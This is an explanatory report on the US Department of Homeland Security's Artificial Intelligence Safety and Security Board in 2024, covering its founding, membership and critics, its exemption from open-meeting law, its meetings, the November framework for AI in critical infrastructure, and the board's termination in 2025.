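# The DHS Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board: its meetings and deliberations in 2024

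## The board's mandate, members and exemption from open-meeting rules

The Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board was a committee of company heads, civil rights leaders, researchers and public officials that advised the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) on artificial intelligence in critical infrastructure. Alejandro Mayorkas, then Secretary of Homeland Security, announced it on April 26, 2024 and chaired it. The board first met on May 6, and DHS consulted it on voluntary guidance that the department published on November 14. Mayorkas exempted the board from the federal law that requires advisory committees to meet in public. Outsiders therefore know about its discussions mostly from its founding documents, people who took part and the guidance.

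Critical infrastructure, in US policy, means sixteen sectors whose failure would harm the whole country. On a call with reporters on launch day, Mayorkas listed defense, energy, transportation, information technology, financial services, and food and agriculture among them, according to The Record's *DHS announces AI safety board with OpenAI founder, CEOs of Microsoft, Nvidia*. DHS worried that an operator in these sectors might install an AI system that fails, and that an attacker might use AI to break in. It had already warned in its 2024 threat assessment that AI tools could make cyberattacks on pipelines and railways larger, faster and more evasive.

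### From the executive order to the Federal Register notice

President Biden ordered the board's creation in Executive Order 14110, his order on AI of October 30, 2023. Section 4.3, which appears with the rest of the order in the Federal Register (2023), has five instructions on protecting critical infrastructure:

- Agencies that oversee infrastructure had 90 days to send DHS an assessment of how AI might expose their sectors to failures and attacks, and had to repeat the exercise every year.
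- The Treasury had 150 days to publish a report on how financial institutions can manage AI-specific cybersecurity risks.
- DHS had 180 days to work the AI Risk Management Framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) into safety guidelines for infrastructure owners and operators.
- White House officials then had 240 days to coordinate steps toward making those guidelines, or parts of them, mandatory.
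- DHS had to set up the board, with AI experts from the private sector, academia and government, to advise on security, resilience and incident response.

Only the last of these had no deadline. Biden also gave the board no role in deciding which guidelines should become binding; that was the responsibility of the White House and the regulators. President Trump rescinded the order on January 20, 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

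DHS took almost six months to act. On the morning of the launch, it filed a notice titled *Establishment of the Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board* (2024) with the Federal Register, the government's official journal. Under the notice, the board's duties are "solely advisory", and members only submit information, advice and recommendations to the Secretary. DHS wanted advice that was specific, actionable, timely and strategic, and suggested emergent risks, threat mitigation and guardrails for operators as possible subjects.

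The notice gave the Secretary nearly all the control over the board. He appointed up to thirty-five members for two-year terms, which he could renew twice or end early at will. He chaired the meetings, directed the discussions and chose a vice chair, also for two years. He had no vote, which implies that the members might have voted on something, but DHS did not specify what they would vote on or how many of them had to be present. The notice also does not mention subcommittees, minutes, how often the board would meet or whether its advice would be published.

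The founding documents also differ on whom the board was supposed to advise. The notice lists only the Secretary. Biden had also included the federal government's "critical infrastructure community". In its press announcement, reprinted in SecurityInfoWatch's *New DHS Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board tags public/private sectors* (2024), DHS promised advice to the Secretary, the infrastructure community, other private companies with a stake and "the broader public". The board could hardly advise the public without publishing something, which advising the Secretary alone would not require. The notice is the more formal of the two DHS documents, and nothing in it obliged Mayorkas to pass on what he heard.

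DHS also assigned the board two initial tasks in the announcement. The board would give the Secretary and the infrastructure community actionable recommendations for adopting AI safely, and it would create a forum where DHS, infrastructure operators and AI companies could share information about security risks. According to the press release, DHS planned to convene the board first in early May and quarterly after that, but neither the order nor the notice set a schedule.

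### The first members and their critics

Mayorkas filled twenty-two of the thirty-five seats. DHS published the names alphabetically; the list below groups them by the type of organization each member came from.

| Group | Number | Members |
|---|---|---|
| Technology companies | 10 | Sam Altman (OpenAI), Dario Amodei (Anthropic), Jensen Huang (NVIDIA), Arvind Krishna (IBM), Satya Nadella (Microsoft), Shantanu Narayen (Adobe), Sundar Pichai (Alphabet), Chuck Robbins (Cisco), Adam Selipsky (Amazon Web Services), Lisa Su (AMD) |
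| Other large companies | 3 | Ed Bastian (Delta Air Lines), Vicki Hollub (Occidental Petroleum), Kathy Warden (Northrop Grumman) |
| Civil rights and civil liberties groups | 3 | Alexandra Reeve Givens (Center for Democracy and Technology), Damon Hewitt (Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law), Maya Wiley (Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights) |
| Research and AI evaluation | 3 | Rumman Chowdhury (Humane Intelligence), Fei-Fei Li (Stanford), Nicol Turner Lee (Brookings Institution) |
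| Public officials | 3 | Bruce Harrell (Mayor of Seattle), Wes Moore (Governor of Maryland), Arati Prabhakar (White House Office of Science and Technology Policy) |

Thirteen of the board's twenty-two members ran large companies. The Associated Press summarized the membership as "Corporate executives dominate" in a story that SecurityWeek published as *Tech CEOs Altman, Nadella, Pichai and Others Join Government AI Safety Board*. Only Delta and Occidental represented the airlines, oil producers, grids, banks, farms and hospitals that would be affected by the board's advice, though the technology firms also belong to a critical sector.

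The members had different technologies in mind. In statements DHS released with the list, Bastian wrote about software that schedules crews and predicts turbulence, and Krishna about using AI to analyze threats and defend infrastructure against cyberattack. Amodei brought up safety testing of the most advanced systems, and Wiley was concerned about the spread of bias and hate speech online. An Ars Technica article, reposted as Creative Collaboration's *Critics question tech-heavy lineup of new Homeland Security AI safety board* (2024), took Bastian's remark as a sign of trouble ahead, because "AI" covers so many kinds of software that no two members could be sure they were discussing the same one.

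The same article quoted Timnit Gebru, founder of the Distributed AI Research Institute, who objected to OpenAI's presence on the board and wrote on LinkedIn that "Foxes guarding the hen house is an understatement." In ITPro's *Concerns raised over lack of open source representation on Homeland Security*, Joseph Thacker, a security researcher at the software company AppOmni, complained that he saw nobody on the board from the open-source community, which builds on models that anyone may download and modify. He argued that companies that sell access to closed models have a commercial reason to advise against open ones and can present that advice as a matter of safety. He still expected the board to spread useful knowledge of how AI systems work, and he wanted it to write a practical standard for AI security.

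On the launch call, Mayorkas told reporters it was "very important to bring key developers" onto the board because of their experience and their power to shape the technology. According to FedScoop's *DHS launches safety and security board focused on AI and critical infrastructure*, he had helped choose the members and had "no hesitation" about Altman. He said he picked Moore and Harrell because they were ahead of others in thinking about AI's uses and risks. He left out social media companies such as Meta and X because he considered their business separate from the board's main purpose. FedScoop noted that social media is not one of the sixteen sectors.

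The news site DailyAI wondered whether Meta and Elon Musk's xAI were really left out because they had released models openly. Nothing Mayorkas said supports that suspicion. But his explanation does not answer Thacker either, because many open-source developers have no social network and thirteen seats were empty. Gebru and Mayorkas both started from the fact that the companies that know most about these systems also have the most to gain from lenient advice, but Mayorkas judged their knowledge worth the risk.

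Mayorkas was less forthcoming about what the board would do. The Record described him as tight-lipped on how DHS was defending infrastructure against AI or using AI to protect it. When a reporter raised the robocalls that had imitated Biden's voice before New Hampshire's January primary, Mayorkas cited them as a reason for having the board. He told the Wall Street Journal that a failure to deploy AI safely in critical infrastructure "can be devastating" (quoted in Morris, 2024, *Sam Altman, Jensen Huang, and more join the federal AI safety board*).

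### The exemption from FACA

Most committees of outsiders that advise the federal government work under the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 (FACA). *The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)*, an overview for Congress by Stuessy and Marchsteiner (2024), counts 1,021 of these committees in fiscal year 2023 and traces the law to complaints that advisory committees had multiplied and that their work was neither consistent nor transparent. The Senate committee behind the bill warned in 1972 that without public scrutiny, outsiders could exert "subjective influence not in the public interest" on federal officials.

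The main duties of a federal advisory committee are in the U.S. Code's *Advisory committee procedures* (2022). A committee must open its meetings to the public and let interested people file statements. It must make its agendas, drafts, working papers and reports available for public inspection, subject to the exceptions in the Freedom of Information Act. It must also keep detailed minutes that name those present and accurately describe what they discussed and concluded, and the chair must certify them. Federal regulations require at least 15 days' public notice of a meeting, in most cases, and certified minutes within 90 days after it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)* (2023).

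Under FACA, an agency head can also close any part of a meeting on one of ten legal grounds, such as protecting trade secrets, by giving the reasons in writing. The committee must then give the public a summary of its activities at least once a year.

Unlike most departments, DHS can exempt its advisory committees from FACA entirely. Section 871(a) of the Homeland Security Act of 2002, codified in the U.S. Code's *Domestic Security* title, gives the Secretary this power and sets no criteria for using it. The Secretary need only publish a notice that announces the committee and identifies "its purpose and membership". DHS's notice for the board described the kinds of people who would serve but did not name them; the names appeared in the press announcement. It is unclear from the statute's wording whether such a description is enough to "identify" the membership.

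Biden's instruction to DHS to use section 871 did not require the exemption from open-meeting rules, which Mayorkas chose to use. DHS twice gave the reason in its notice as "the sensitive nature of the subject matter involved" and did not elaborate.

The exemption did not stop DHS from keeping or publishing minutes. It covered only FACA, so anyone could still ask DHS for records about the board under the Freedom of Information Act, though that law gives access only to existing documents.

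The exemption also bears on Thacker's worry about conflicts of interest. DHS appointed only "representative members", people who speak for an outside organization or interest and do not become government employees. Agencies expect such members to be partial and, according to Stuessy and Marchsteiner, do not review them for conflicts of interest. FACA offsets that partiality by requiring a fairly balanced membership and letting the public watch meetings. DHS promised a "balanced membership" in its notice, with DHS as the judge of what counted as balance, but the exemption removed the requirement to let the public watch.

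### What minutes would have added

The Information Security and Privacy Advisory Board, a group of security specialists that works with NIST, does operate under FACA. It met in Washington on March 20 and 21, 2024, five weeks before Mayorkas launched his board. Its *Meeting Minutes* (2024) are public and begin with the names and employers of twelve members, including an official from DHS's own cybersecurity agency and an executive from Google Cloud.

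After that, a reader can tell who asked each question. Alex Gantman of Qualcomm asked how many months or years of work had piled up at the National Vulnerability Database, the government's catalog of known software flaws. Matthew Scholl of NIST acknowledged this weakness in national cybersecurity on the record. He said his staff normally processed 200 to 400 entries a week but had slowed down, and that between 2,000 and 4,000 had recently arrived from a single source within days. He had not yet worked out the staff hours needed.

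Phil Venables of Google Cloud listed the government bodies then working on AI, including the effort at DHS, and asked whether anyone was checking for overlaps and gaps. Kevin Stine of NIST mentioned ad hoc collaboration and some interagency mechanisms but, according to the minutes, named no single council with that job. An ethics lawyer told the members that they could not sign their companies' comments to the government, and Cristin Flynn Goodwin objected that this would shut out every expert who advises the government. Later in the same briefing, Venables said that nothing the group discusses is confidential.

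Minutes like these paraphrase what was said and can make a meeting look tidier than it was. The comparison is also a little unfair to DHS, because nobody at the March meeting had to explain how to bring down a particular power grid. Officials spent much of that meeting briefing specialists on their programs, and the ethics lawyer counted only the final hour, when members would consider recommendations, as deliberation.

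The best argument for the exemption is that operators will not describe weaknesses in their defenses in front of people who might exploit them. One of the board's two opening tasks was to share information on security risks. A weaker argument, which DHS did not make, is that executives may well speak more freely without an audience. The listeners most likely to inhibit Altman were Nadella, Pichai and Amodei, who were also members.

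FACA already allows committees to close parts of meetings, and sensitivity is a good reason to do so, but it is a much weaker reason to drop the duty to announce meetings, record attendance and summarize the year's work. The board's other initial task was to write recommendations on safe adoption for thousands of operators, which hardly required secrecy. Committees that deal with security can also meet in public. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, won court rulings that the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence was subject to FACA. According to EPIC's *Federal Advisory Committee Act* page, the commission then had to hold public meetings and release thousands of pages of records. Unlike the board, the commission was not a DHS committee, so section 871 could not exempt it.

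There is also a case for the exemption. Under FACA, closing individual meetings or parts of them requires written findings and advance notice, and can lead to lawsuits like that one. FACA also requires less openness than it appears to, because members may do preparatory work in private and the law doesn't cover subcommittees that report only to their parent committee. A board under FACA might have held its frankest conversations in such a subcommittee.

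In the remarks the press reported, Gebru and Thacker criticized the board's membership but not its exemption from open-meeting rules. The two issues are connected. In 1972 the Senate warned about outsiders with their own interests advising officials unobserved, and that warning applies with some force to a board on which thirteen of twenty-two members ran large companies.

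## What Mayorkas and members said about the meetings

The sources consulted contain no minutes of the board's first meeting, held on Monday, May 6, 2024, so most of what outsiders can learn about the meeting comes from the board's chairman, Mayorkas. The next day he gave a keynote at the RSA Conference, a cybersecurity conference in San Francisco, and took part in a roundtable with reporters. Rumman Chowdhury of Humane Intelligence, a member of the board, joined him on stage. RSA Conference's *Homeland Security in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* advertised their session as a fireside chat about how DHS could realize AI's potential and protect the public from its harms. Mayorkas moved between the meeting, his own opinions and DHS's projects.

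### The first meeting, according to its chairman

Mayorkas was "short on details", according to SC Media (2024), but he said the agenda was to lay out the first principles behind the board's work and define each participant's roles and responsibilities. He said the members had a "very robust discussion" about what "safe" means when people use AI. They also discussed "dual use", the problem that the same technology serves both attackers and defenders.

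It made sense to start by defining "safe", because the members had many kinds of software in mind. An airline might call its scheduling software safe if it rarely fails, while a civil rights lawyer would also ask whether it treats people equally. In GovCIO Media & Research's *DHS AI Board Sees Civil Rights as ‘Part and Parcel’*, Mayorkas said "what we heard yesterday" at the meeting was that the implications of AI for civil rights and civil liberties "really are part and parcel of safety". He did not attribute the point to any particular member.

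It is less clear who brought up implicit bias, prejudice that people hold without noticing and can build into software. According to The Record's *Mayorkas*, several members warned of its "potential perpetuation". The Register quoted him at greater length. In that quotation, he used the phrase in his own argument that a use of AI which might perpetuate implicit bias could not count as safe, and he did not mention the members.

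Both reports could be right, because Mayorkas may have credited the members at the roundtable. But The Record's summary is imprecise in at least one other place. It describes the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) as training refugee case agents, whereas The Register quotes Mayorkas describing two separate projects, one for FEMA and one for officers who work with refugees. The reference to "several members" is plausible, but it rests on one reporter's paraphrase.

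The Record also reported that the members discussed the security of critical infrastructure and that the board had "kickstarted" work on two kinds of plan, one to "develop and advance our defense against the malicious use of AI" and the other to guard against the unintended consequences of using it. This is the closest Mayorkas came to reporting a decision, but he didn't say in the published remarks who would write the plans or when they were due.

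Mayorkas told the conference that he had come out of the meeting thinking the board could play a "very, very significant role" in "driving harmonization" because of who its members were. The Record took this to mean bringing different countries' AI laws into line. The meeting may have given him the idea, but he did not say that a member had proposed it.

GovCIO Media & Research also quoted him as saying that "[the board works] very closely with our international partners", above all the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. An editor inserted the words in brackets. The board had met only once and could hardly have worked closely with foreign governments, so Mayorkas was probably talking about DHS.

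He also described three DHS pilot programs, which are easy to confuse with the board's business:

- Investigators were loading their criminal case reports into a database so that AI could find connections between them, such as a link between a narcotics case on the West Coast and a money-laundering case on the East Coast.
- FEMA wanted to help communities with few resources apply for disaster grants.
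- Trainee refugee officers could practice interviews on a language model that played a refugee. DHS had trained it to be reticent, because people who have been through trauma often are.

The Register reported these programs separately from the meeting. They may still have come up there, since The Record reported that members discussed the civil rights implications of DHS's own use of AI. Biden had asked the board to advise only on critical infrastructure. Either the members went beyond that mandate on the first day, or Mayorkas conflated two subjects when he summarized the meeting.

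### What Chowdhury added

In press reports, Chowdhury mostly defended the board's membership rather than describing the meeting. She said the board was "more than just heavy hitters in tech", according to SC Media. Mayorkas supported her by pointing to its academics and civil rights leaders, and said that civilians made up nearly half of the board. His figure was high, since only six of the twenty-two members on the April list were researchers or civil rights leaders.

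Chowdhury did not work for any of the companies that critics were worried about, which makes her defense somewhat more credible. But she was sharing a stage with the official who had appointed her and answering a question about who sat on the board. Her quoted remarks don't mention what anyone said in the meeting.

She is the only member whose remarks from around that time appear in the sources consulted, though others may have commented on the meeting elsewhere. SecurityInfoWatch reprinted statements from members, but these date from the launch, ten days before the meeting, and can only show what they expected of it. Shantanu Narayen of Adobe, for example, looked forward to sharing "learnings and recommendations" with Mayorkas.

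### A different list in November

When DHS published the framework on November 14, Biometric Update's *DHS releases framework for the use of AI in critical infrastructure* reported that the members had identified several problems when they first met in May, including a lack of common approaches to deploying AI, physical security flaws and a reluctance within industries to share information. Miliard's *DHS intros framework for AI safety and security, in healthcare and elsewhere* lists the same three problems in nearly the same words but does not say when the members identified them. Both reporters probably took the list from the same DHS text, in which case their reports are not independent evidence.

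| Subject | Mayorkas's account, May 7 | Press accounts, November |
|---|---|---|
| Civil rights and implicit bias | Part of safety; several members warned about bias, in The Record's version | Not on the list |
| Malicious use and unintended consequences | The board had started work on plans | Not on the list |
| Consistency | Mayorkas hoped to bring countries' rules closer together | Members saw no common approaches to deploying AI |
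| Physical security | Not mentioned separately from infrastructure security | Members identified flaws |
| Sharing information | Not mentioned | Members saw reluctance within industries |

The two accounts don't contradict each other. Neither is presented as complete, and the executives, officials and civil rights leaders could have covered everything in the table in one meeting. Physical security may well have come up in the discussion of infrastructure that Mayorkas mentioned in May. The accounts overlap less on consistency than they appear to, because an agreement between governments about AI law would not settle how two power companies should install the same software.

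The absence of civil rights from the November list is more striking, because Mayorkas had stressed them so heavily in May. In the statement that Biometric Update quoted, DHS still promised that the framework would help protect civil rights and civil liberties, so the board had not dropped the subject. DHS probably chose its examples to suit the occasion. In May, critics were complaining that technology companies dominated the board, and Mayorkas had good reason to show that other members had influence. In November, DHS was introducing a document that addressed physical security and information sharing, so it mentioned those problems.

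In statements accompanying the framework, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei praised its provisions on testing models, and NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang said it would help "safeguard society". Neither described the discussions that led to the framework in the remarks quoted by Biometric Update and Miliard.

Mayorkas is the only person named in either account. The "several members" who warned about bias could have been the three civil rights leaders, or they could have included Sam Altman and Satya Nadella. A warning from a company that sells AI models would be better evidence of the board's overall opinion than a warning from an organization that fights discrimination. "Robust" is often a polite word for disagreement, but if members disagreed, Mayorkas did not say about what. His reported remarks also leave out how many of the twenty-two members attended and whether they voted on anything.

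Mayorkas had chosen the members himself and had an interest in making them look useful. But he also volunteered that they had discussed bias, which was not especially flattering to his department if The Record is right that they meant DHS's own use of AI.

### From May to November

DHS planned quarterly meetings, which would have put the second around August and the third around November. The sources consulted give no date or agenda for any meeting after May 6, so they don't confirm that either took place. SC Media reported that Mayorkas had said in San Francisco that the members would also "converse daily". He can't have meant "daily" literally, but he evidently expected much of the work to happen between meetings.

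Work was certainly under way by September 18, when Mayorkas spoke with Marc Benioff, the chief executive of the software company Salesforce, at its annual Dreamforce conference. According to TechRadar's live blog of the event, *Dreamforce 2024* (2024), he said the board's key task was to develop "a framework that defines roles and responsibilities" for AI developers, cloud companies and the organizations that use AI. He began with "What we're trying to do", so DHS had presumably not finished the framework. He said the "magic" lay in bringing everyone together, but the blog does not record him saying when the members had last met.

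"Roles and responsibilities" was already on the agenda in May. SC Media's report seems to use the phrase for the members' own jobs on the board, but by September Mayorkas was applying it to whole industries. The idea may have broadened over the summer. Or the reporter may have mistaken a remark about the industry for one about the board, in which case the members were already discussing the outline of the framework on their first day.

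At the November briefing, Mayorkas said that industry had been "intensely engaged" in writing the guidelines and that all twenty-three board members supported them, according to Federal News Network's *DHS unveils ‘practical’ AI responsibilities for critical infrastructure*. DHS had announced twenty-two members in April. FedScoop's *DHS secretary hopes Trump admin will preserve agency’s AI board* reports that he had also spoken with individual companies and organizations about putting the guidelines into practice.

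All this makes it very likely that members and DHS were in contact between May and November, whether in full meetings, by phone, or through staff comments on drafts. If DHS collected comments from each company separately, every member could have endorsed the final text without the board deliberating together. Altman, for example, might never have had to answer an objection from Maya Wiley. Mayorkas told reporters that it was "exceedingly rare" for leading AI developers to engage directly with civil society on such questions, which suggests at least some exchange between them, but the May meeting alone would be enough to explain his remark.

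### The end of the membership

Mayorkas told reporters at the same briefing that he hoped the board would persist under the next administration. It lost all its members on January 20, 2025, the day Trump took office, when acting Secretary Benjamine Huffman ended every membership on DHS's advisory committees with immediate effect. In his memo, quoted in the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS terminates all advisory committee members* (2025), Huffman cited a commitment to "eliminating the misuse of resources" and to putting national security first. Reuters, which saw the letter, noted that DHS had advisory bodies on artificial intelligence among other subjects. The board's first members had served less than nine months of their two-year terms.

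Huffman dismissed the members of every committee, so his memo is weak evidence of what the new administration thought of this one. Annie Fixler of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank, told Cybersecurity Dive that replacing members is fairly standard when administrations change. She was more worried about an investigation by another DHS body, the Cyber Safety Review Board, into Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking group that had broken into American telephone companies.

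Senator Gary Peters, the senior Democrat on the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, wrote to the new Secretary, Kristi Noem, on January 29, 2025, with the same investigation in mind. He accepted that presidents have a right to their own advisers but called it "brash and shortsighted" to dismiss the old ones with no replacements ready. He urged Noem to reinstate the members or quickly appoint qualified people.

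Peters mentioned the AI board only in the list he attached of "some active advisory committees", where he gave Executive Order 14110 as the board's authority. By then the board had no members and Trump had rescinded the order, so "active" can only have meant that DHS had not yet formally abolished the board.

DHS's *Notice of Termination of Discretionary Federal Advisory Committees* (2025), scheduled for publication on March 13, lists the Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board among eight bodies that the Secretary terminated effective March 7. DHS said that ending them was in the department's "best interest", following a February order from Trump on reducing the federal bureaucracy. It cited FACA as one of its legal grounds, even though Mayorkas had exempted the board from that law. DHS probably used the same wording for all eight bodies.

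## The November 2024 framework and how it was produced

On November 14, 2024, DHS published the *Roles and Responsibilities Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Critical Infrastructure*. It is the only document in the sources consulted that the board helped produce, so it is the best evidence of what the members worked on. It is weaker evidence of their individual views, because DHS presented it as a text that they all supported, and none of the press reports or legal analyses traces a recommendation to a particular member.

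### Five groups, five responsibilities, three risks

DHS wrote recommendations for five groups: cloud and computing providers, AI developers, owners and operators of critical infrastructure, civil society, and the public sector. Some organizations belong to more than one group. Microsoft and Google, for example, rent out computing power and also develop models. A city-owned water utility operates critical infrastructure and is also part of the public sector, which, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster, includes government-controlled entities.

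The advice covers five areas of responsibility: securing environments, designing models and systems responsibly, governing data, deploying AI safely and securely, and monitoring its performance and impact. DHS wanted it to reduce three kinds of risk, which Reed, in *Inside the DHS’s AI security guidelines for critical infrastructure*, explains:

- **Attacks using AI.** Someone uses AI to plan, automate or scale up a physical attack or a cyberattack, for example by generating messages that trick employees into giving up passwords.
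- **Attacks targeting AI systems.** Someone manipulates or interrupts an AI system that supports infrastructure.
- **Failures in design and implementation.** Nobody attacks anything, but the system malfunctions, perhaps because it is brittle or because its operators cannot tell how it reaches its outputs.

The framework also ranks risks by how far the damage would spread, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. The lowest of its four levels covers flaws that disrupt one operator and the local people it serves. The second covers problems that affect a whole sector, such as AI failures at energy or water utilities. The third covers failures that spread from one sector to others, such as a cyberattack on information technology that cuts off access to other services. The highest covers widespread harm to safety or rights, and AI that significantly helps someone make or use weapons, including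 biological and nuclear ones.

### An illustration: a water utility

In this invented example, a town's water utility wants an AI model to recommend how much chlorine to add to the supply. It buys access to the model from a developer, and the model runs on a cloud company's servers. The table applies some of the recommendations in Baker McKenzie's summary to the utility, the developer and the cloud company.

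| Area | Cloud company | Developer | Water utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Securing environments | Vet suppliers, control access, guard the data center | Control access to the model and its data, plan for incidents | Secure existing computer systems |
| Responsible design | Report vulnerabilities | Build in security from the start, check that the model fits human values | Buy carefully, assess this use of AI, set up human oversight |
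| Data governance | Keep the utility's data confidential and available | Respect privacy, promote good data and outputs | Protect customer data used to adapt the model |
| Safe deployment | Test systems | Evaluate real-world risks, be open with customers | Train staff, tell the public about the AI, include it in emergency plans |
| Monitoring | Watch for anomalies, give customers a way to report harm | Watch for unusual or hostile activity, support independent assessments | Track and share performance data, retest after incidents, keep a backup |

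Another law firm, Alston & Bird, lists more specific requests. The developer should test the model under both normal conditions and a wide range of others, and enable the utility to assess the risks for itself. The cloud company should work out backup plans with the utility.

A faulty sensor could then lead the model to recommend too little chlorine. Under the framework, an employee who can overrule the model should be checking its recommendations, and the utility should have another way to set the dose. After such an error, the utility should also retest the model and share the results with the developer, who can look for the same fault elsewhere. An error confined to one town belongs at the lowest level of risk, but if forty utilities use the same model, it could become a problem for the whole sector, and the developer would probably see that before any of the utilities did.

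The other two groups have less direct jobs. Universities and consumer groups would help write testing standards and make sure they take infrastructure into account. Governments would fund research, set standards through law and regulation, and respond if the water became unsafe.

The framework is voluntary. If the developer refused to share its test results, the utility could cite the framework but would need a contract or a law to compel disclosure.

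### What came from the board and what came from DHS

DHS had defined the three kinds of risk before the board first met. According to Reed, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of DHS, developed them for an earlier set of guidelines. It worked from risk assessments by the agencies that oversee each sector. SC Media dates DHS's announcement of those guidelines to April 29, a week before the board's first meeting.

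Miliard reports that the board "helped identify" the three categories, but the dates make this very unlikely. DHS credited itself with identifying them in its November press release, which appears in Security Today's *DHS Releases Framework for Safe, Secure Deployment of AI in Critical Infrastructure*. Federal News Network and Baker McKenzie credit CISA, which is consistent with the release.

In its release, DHS said the board "identified the need for clear guidance" on what each layer of the AI supply chain should do, from the cloud company through the developer to the operator. The April guidelines give this claim some support, because DHS wrote them for owners and operators and added recommendations for cloud companies and developers in November, after the board had been at work for six months. SC Media's report that "roles and responsibilities" were on the agenda in May also supports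 the claim, but DHS's own officials could have noticed the same gap.

Baker McKenzie credits both DHS and the board with ranking the risks by scale. That would be a second contribution from the board, though the firm does not separate the members' work from the department's.

The five groups also closely resemble the board's membership. At the November 14 briefing, Mayorkas told reporters that he had assembled leaders of cloud providers, model developers, infrastructure operators, civil society and the public sector, which are the framework's five groups in the same order. DHS's April announcement, reprinted by SecurityInfoWatch, had described the members differently, as technology and infrastructure executives, civil rights leaders, academics and policymakers. The groups may reflect the board's membership, or Mayorkas may have redescribed the members to fit the framework.

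The framework's wording is not enough to show which board members influenced it. Morrison Foerster's summary says developers should identify AI-generated content "where technically feasible and commercially reasonable", which sounds like a qualification requested by a company's lawyers. Federal News Network quotes a line saying public agencies "should not fund discriminatory technologies", which Maya Wiley or Damon Hewitt might have proposed. But government officials add qualifications like the first unprompted, and the Biden administration had been warning about discriminatory AI since before the board existed. Earlier drafts could settle the question, but the sources consulted contain none.

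### Consultation, debate and support

Accounts of who wrote the framework differ, and the differences matter for anyone who wants to know how the board deliberated.

The most modest account of the board's role comes from the Associated Press. Boak (2024), in *Homeland Security Department releases framework for using AI in critical infrastructure*, reported that DHS developed the guidelines "in consultation with" the board. That wording suggests DHS did the drafting and asked members for their views, and a single round of written comments would be enough to justify it. It doesn't show whether the members agreed with the result or voted on it, since an agency can consult people and then ignore them.

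DHS went further in its release, calling the framework "the culmination of considerable dialogue and debate among the Board". This wording suggests that members talked to each other as well as to DHS and disagreed about something, but press releases tend to describe any long process this way. DHS did not specify the subject of any disagreement, who took which side or how members resolved it. Mayorkas added that each member had "informed these guidelines" with their own experience, which could be true even if each made only one useful comment. Neither statement shows that a member wrote any of the text.

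The best evidence about dissent is Mayorkas's claim to reporters that all twenty-three members supported the guidelines. Any member who objected could have contradicted him in public, so it's likely that nobody firmly opposed the final text. Some members may have objected to earlier versions and persuaded DHS to change them, or may have given up points they cared about so that DHS could announce unanimous support. Some may also have supported the text despite thinking it was too weak.

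Mayorkas spoke of the board's "support for and endorsement of" the framework, according to Miliard. None of the sources consulted reports a vote, although "endorsement" sounds like a formal act.

A few descriptions treat the board as an author of the framework. Akin's *DHS Issues Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Critical Infrastructure* (2024) describes DHS and the board as publishing it together, and the headline of Livesay's *DHS releases AI safety framework focused on critical infrastructure* (2024) describes the board as developing it. Both are probably shorthand, since the founding notice gave the board solely advisory duties and Mayorkas signed off on the framework as Secretary with a cover letter.

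### Who did the work

The most specific information about the drafting comes from a law firm's announcement of a new partner. Crowell & Moring's *Senior DHS Cyber and Emerging Technology Official Matthew F. Ferraro Joins Crowell* (2025) says that Ferraro helped establish the board, served as its executive director and "led the development" of the framework. His profile, Crowell & Moring's *Matthew F. Ferraro*, says he was also Mayorkas's senior counselor for cybersecurity and emerging technology from 2023 to 2025.

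The firm was advertising Ferraro, whom it had just hired, so it had a reason to make his role sound important. But its claim that he led the work is credible because DHS had already listed him as the contact person in its April notice. The framework was probably a staff-led project inside the Secretary's office. "Led" could mean that Ferraro wrote the text himself or that he managed other people who did, some of whom could have worked for the board's members.

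No source consulted describes a subcommittee or drafting group, or names any other staff member who worked on the framework. Satya Nadella and Sundar Pichai probably did not go through the recommendations line by line, since chief executives usually leave that to their policy staff, but this is a guess based on how such bodies tend to work.

Besides calling industry "intensely engaged", Mayorkas told reporters that it had been "very, very helpful in ensuring that the guidelines are practical", according to Federal News Network. This is decent evidence that companies saw drafts or at least specific proposals, since they could hardly have judged whether the guidelines were practical otherwise.

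In Miliard's fuller version of the remark, Mayorkas said it was rare for developers and civil society to engage directly "and present such a collaborative framework". This wording links their exchange to the document, so he is less likely to have been referring only to the May meeting. In his published remarks, he named industry's contribution but gave no example of anything that a civil rights group or a researcher had changed.

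### Members' reactions

The press reported only positive reactions from members. Jensen Huang of NVIDIA said "we support this effort". Arvind Krishna of IBM called the framework a "powerful tool" and said he looked forward to more work with DHS (Kirkland, 2024, *DHS Issues AI Framework to Secure Critical Infrastructure*).

Dario Amodei of Anthropic was more measured. In the statement Biometric Update quoted, he called the subjects he had praised, such as model testing, "key areas for continued analysis and discussion", so he evidently did not think the framework had settled them.

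All three were on the April list. FedScoop still listed Amodei as a member in November, along with Sam Altman, Fei-Fei Li and Arati Prabhakar. The sources consulted do not identify the twenty-third member. It may be Marc Benioff of Salesforce, who was not on the April list but had interviewed Mayorkas about the board's work in September. Kirkland also quotes Benioff calling the framework a "vital step", but his statement is weak evidence that he joined, because Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo also welcomed the framework and she was not on the list either. Alternatively, several people may have joined and others left, for a net gain of one.

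Huang, Krishna and Amodei all ran technology companies. These articles do not quote Wiley, Hewitt or Alexandra Reeve Givens on the framework, so Mayorkas's word is the only evidence in them that the civil rights leaders supported it.

### What happened to the framework

DHS offered the framework as a set of actions that organizations "can consider, adapt, and implement", in a passage that Livesay quotes. Mayorkas called it "descriptive and not prescriptive", presumably meaning that nobody had to follow its long list of recommendations. He also said it was far more detailed than the voluntary commitments that preceded it. Morrison Foerster contrasts the framework with the European Union's AI Act, which legally requires risk assessment, traceable results and human oversight for high-risk AI in critical infrastructure.

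The framework had no legal force, so it depended on persuasion. Mayorkas expected board members to apply it in their own organizations and to get others to do the same. He told reporters that it would be "a living document" that changed with the industry, according to Boak. He wrote in his cover letter that he planned to adapt it to the needs of particular sectors and discuss it with other governments, according to Baker McKenzie. The firm thought the framework was more likely than the board to survive the change of administration because industry had put so much into it.

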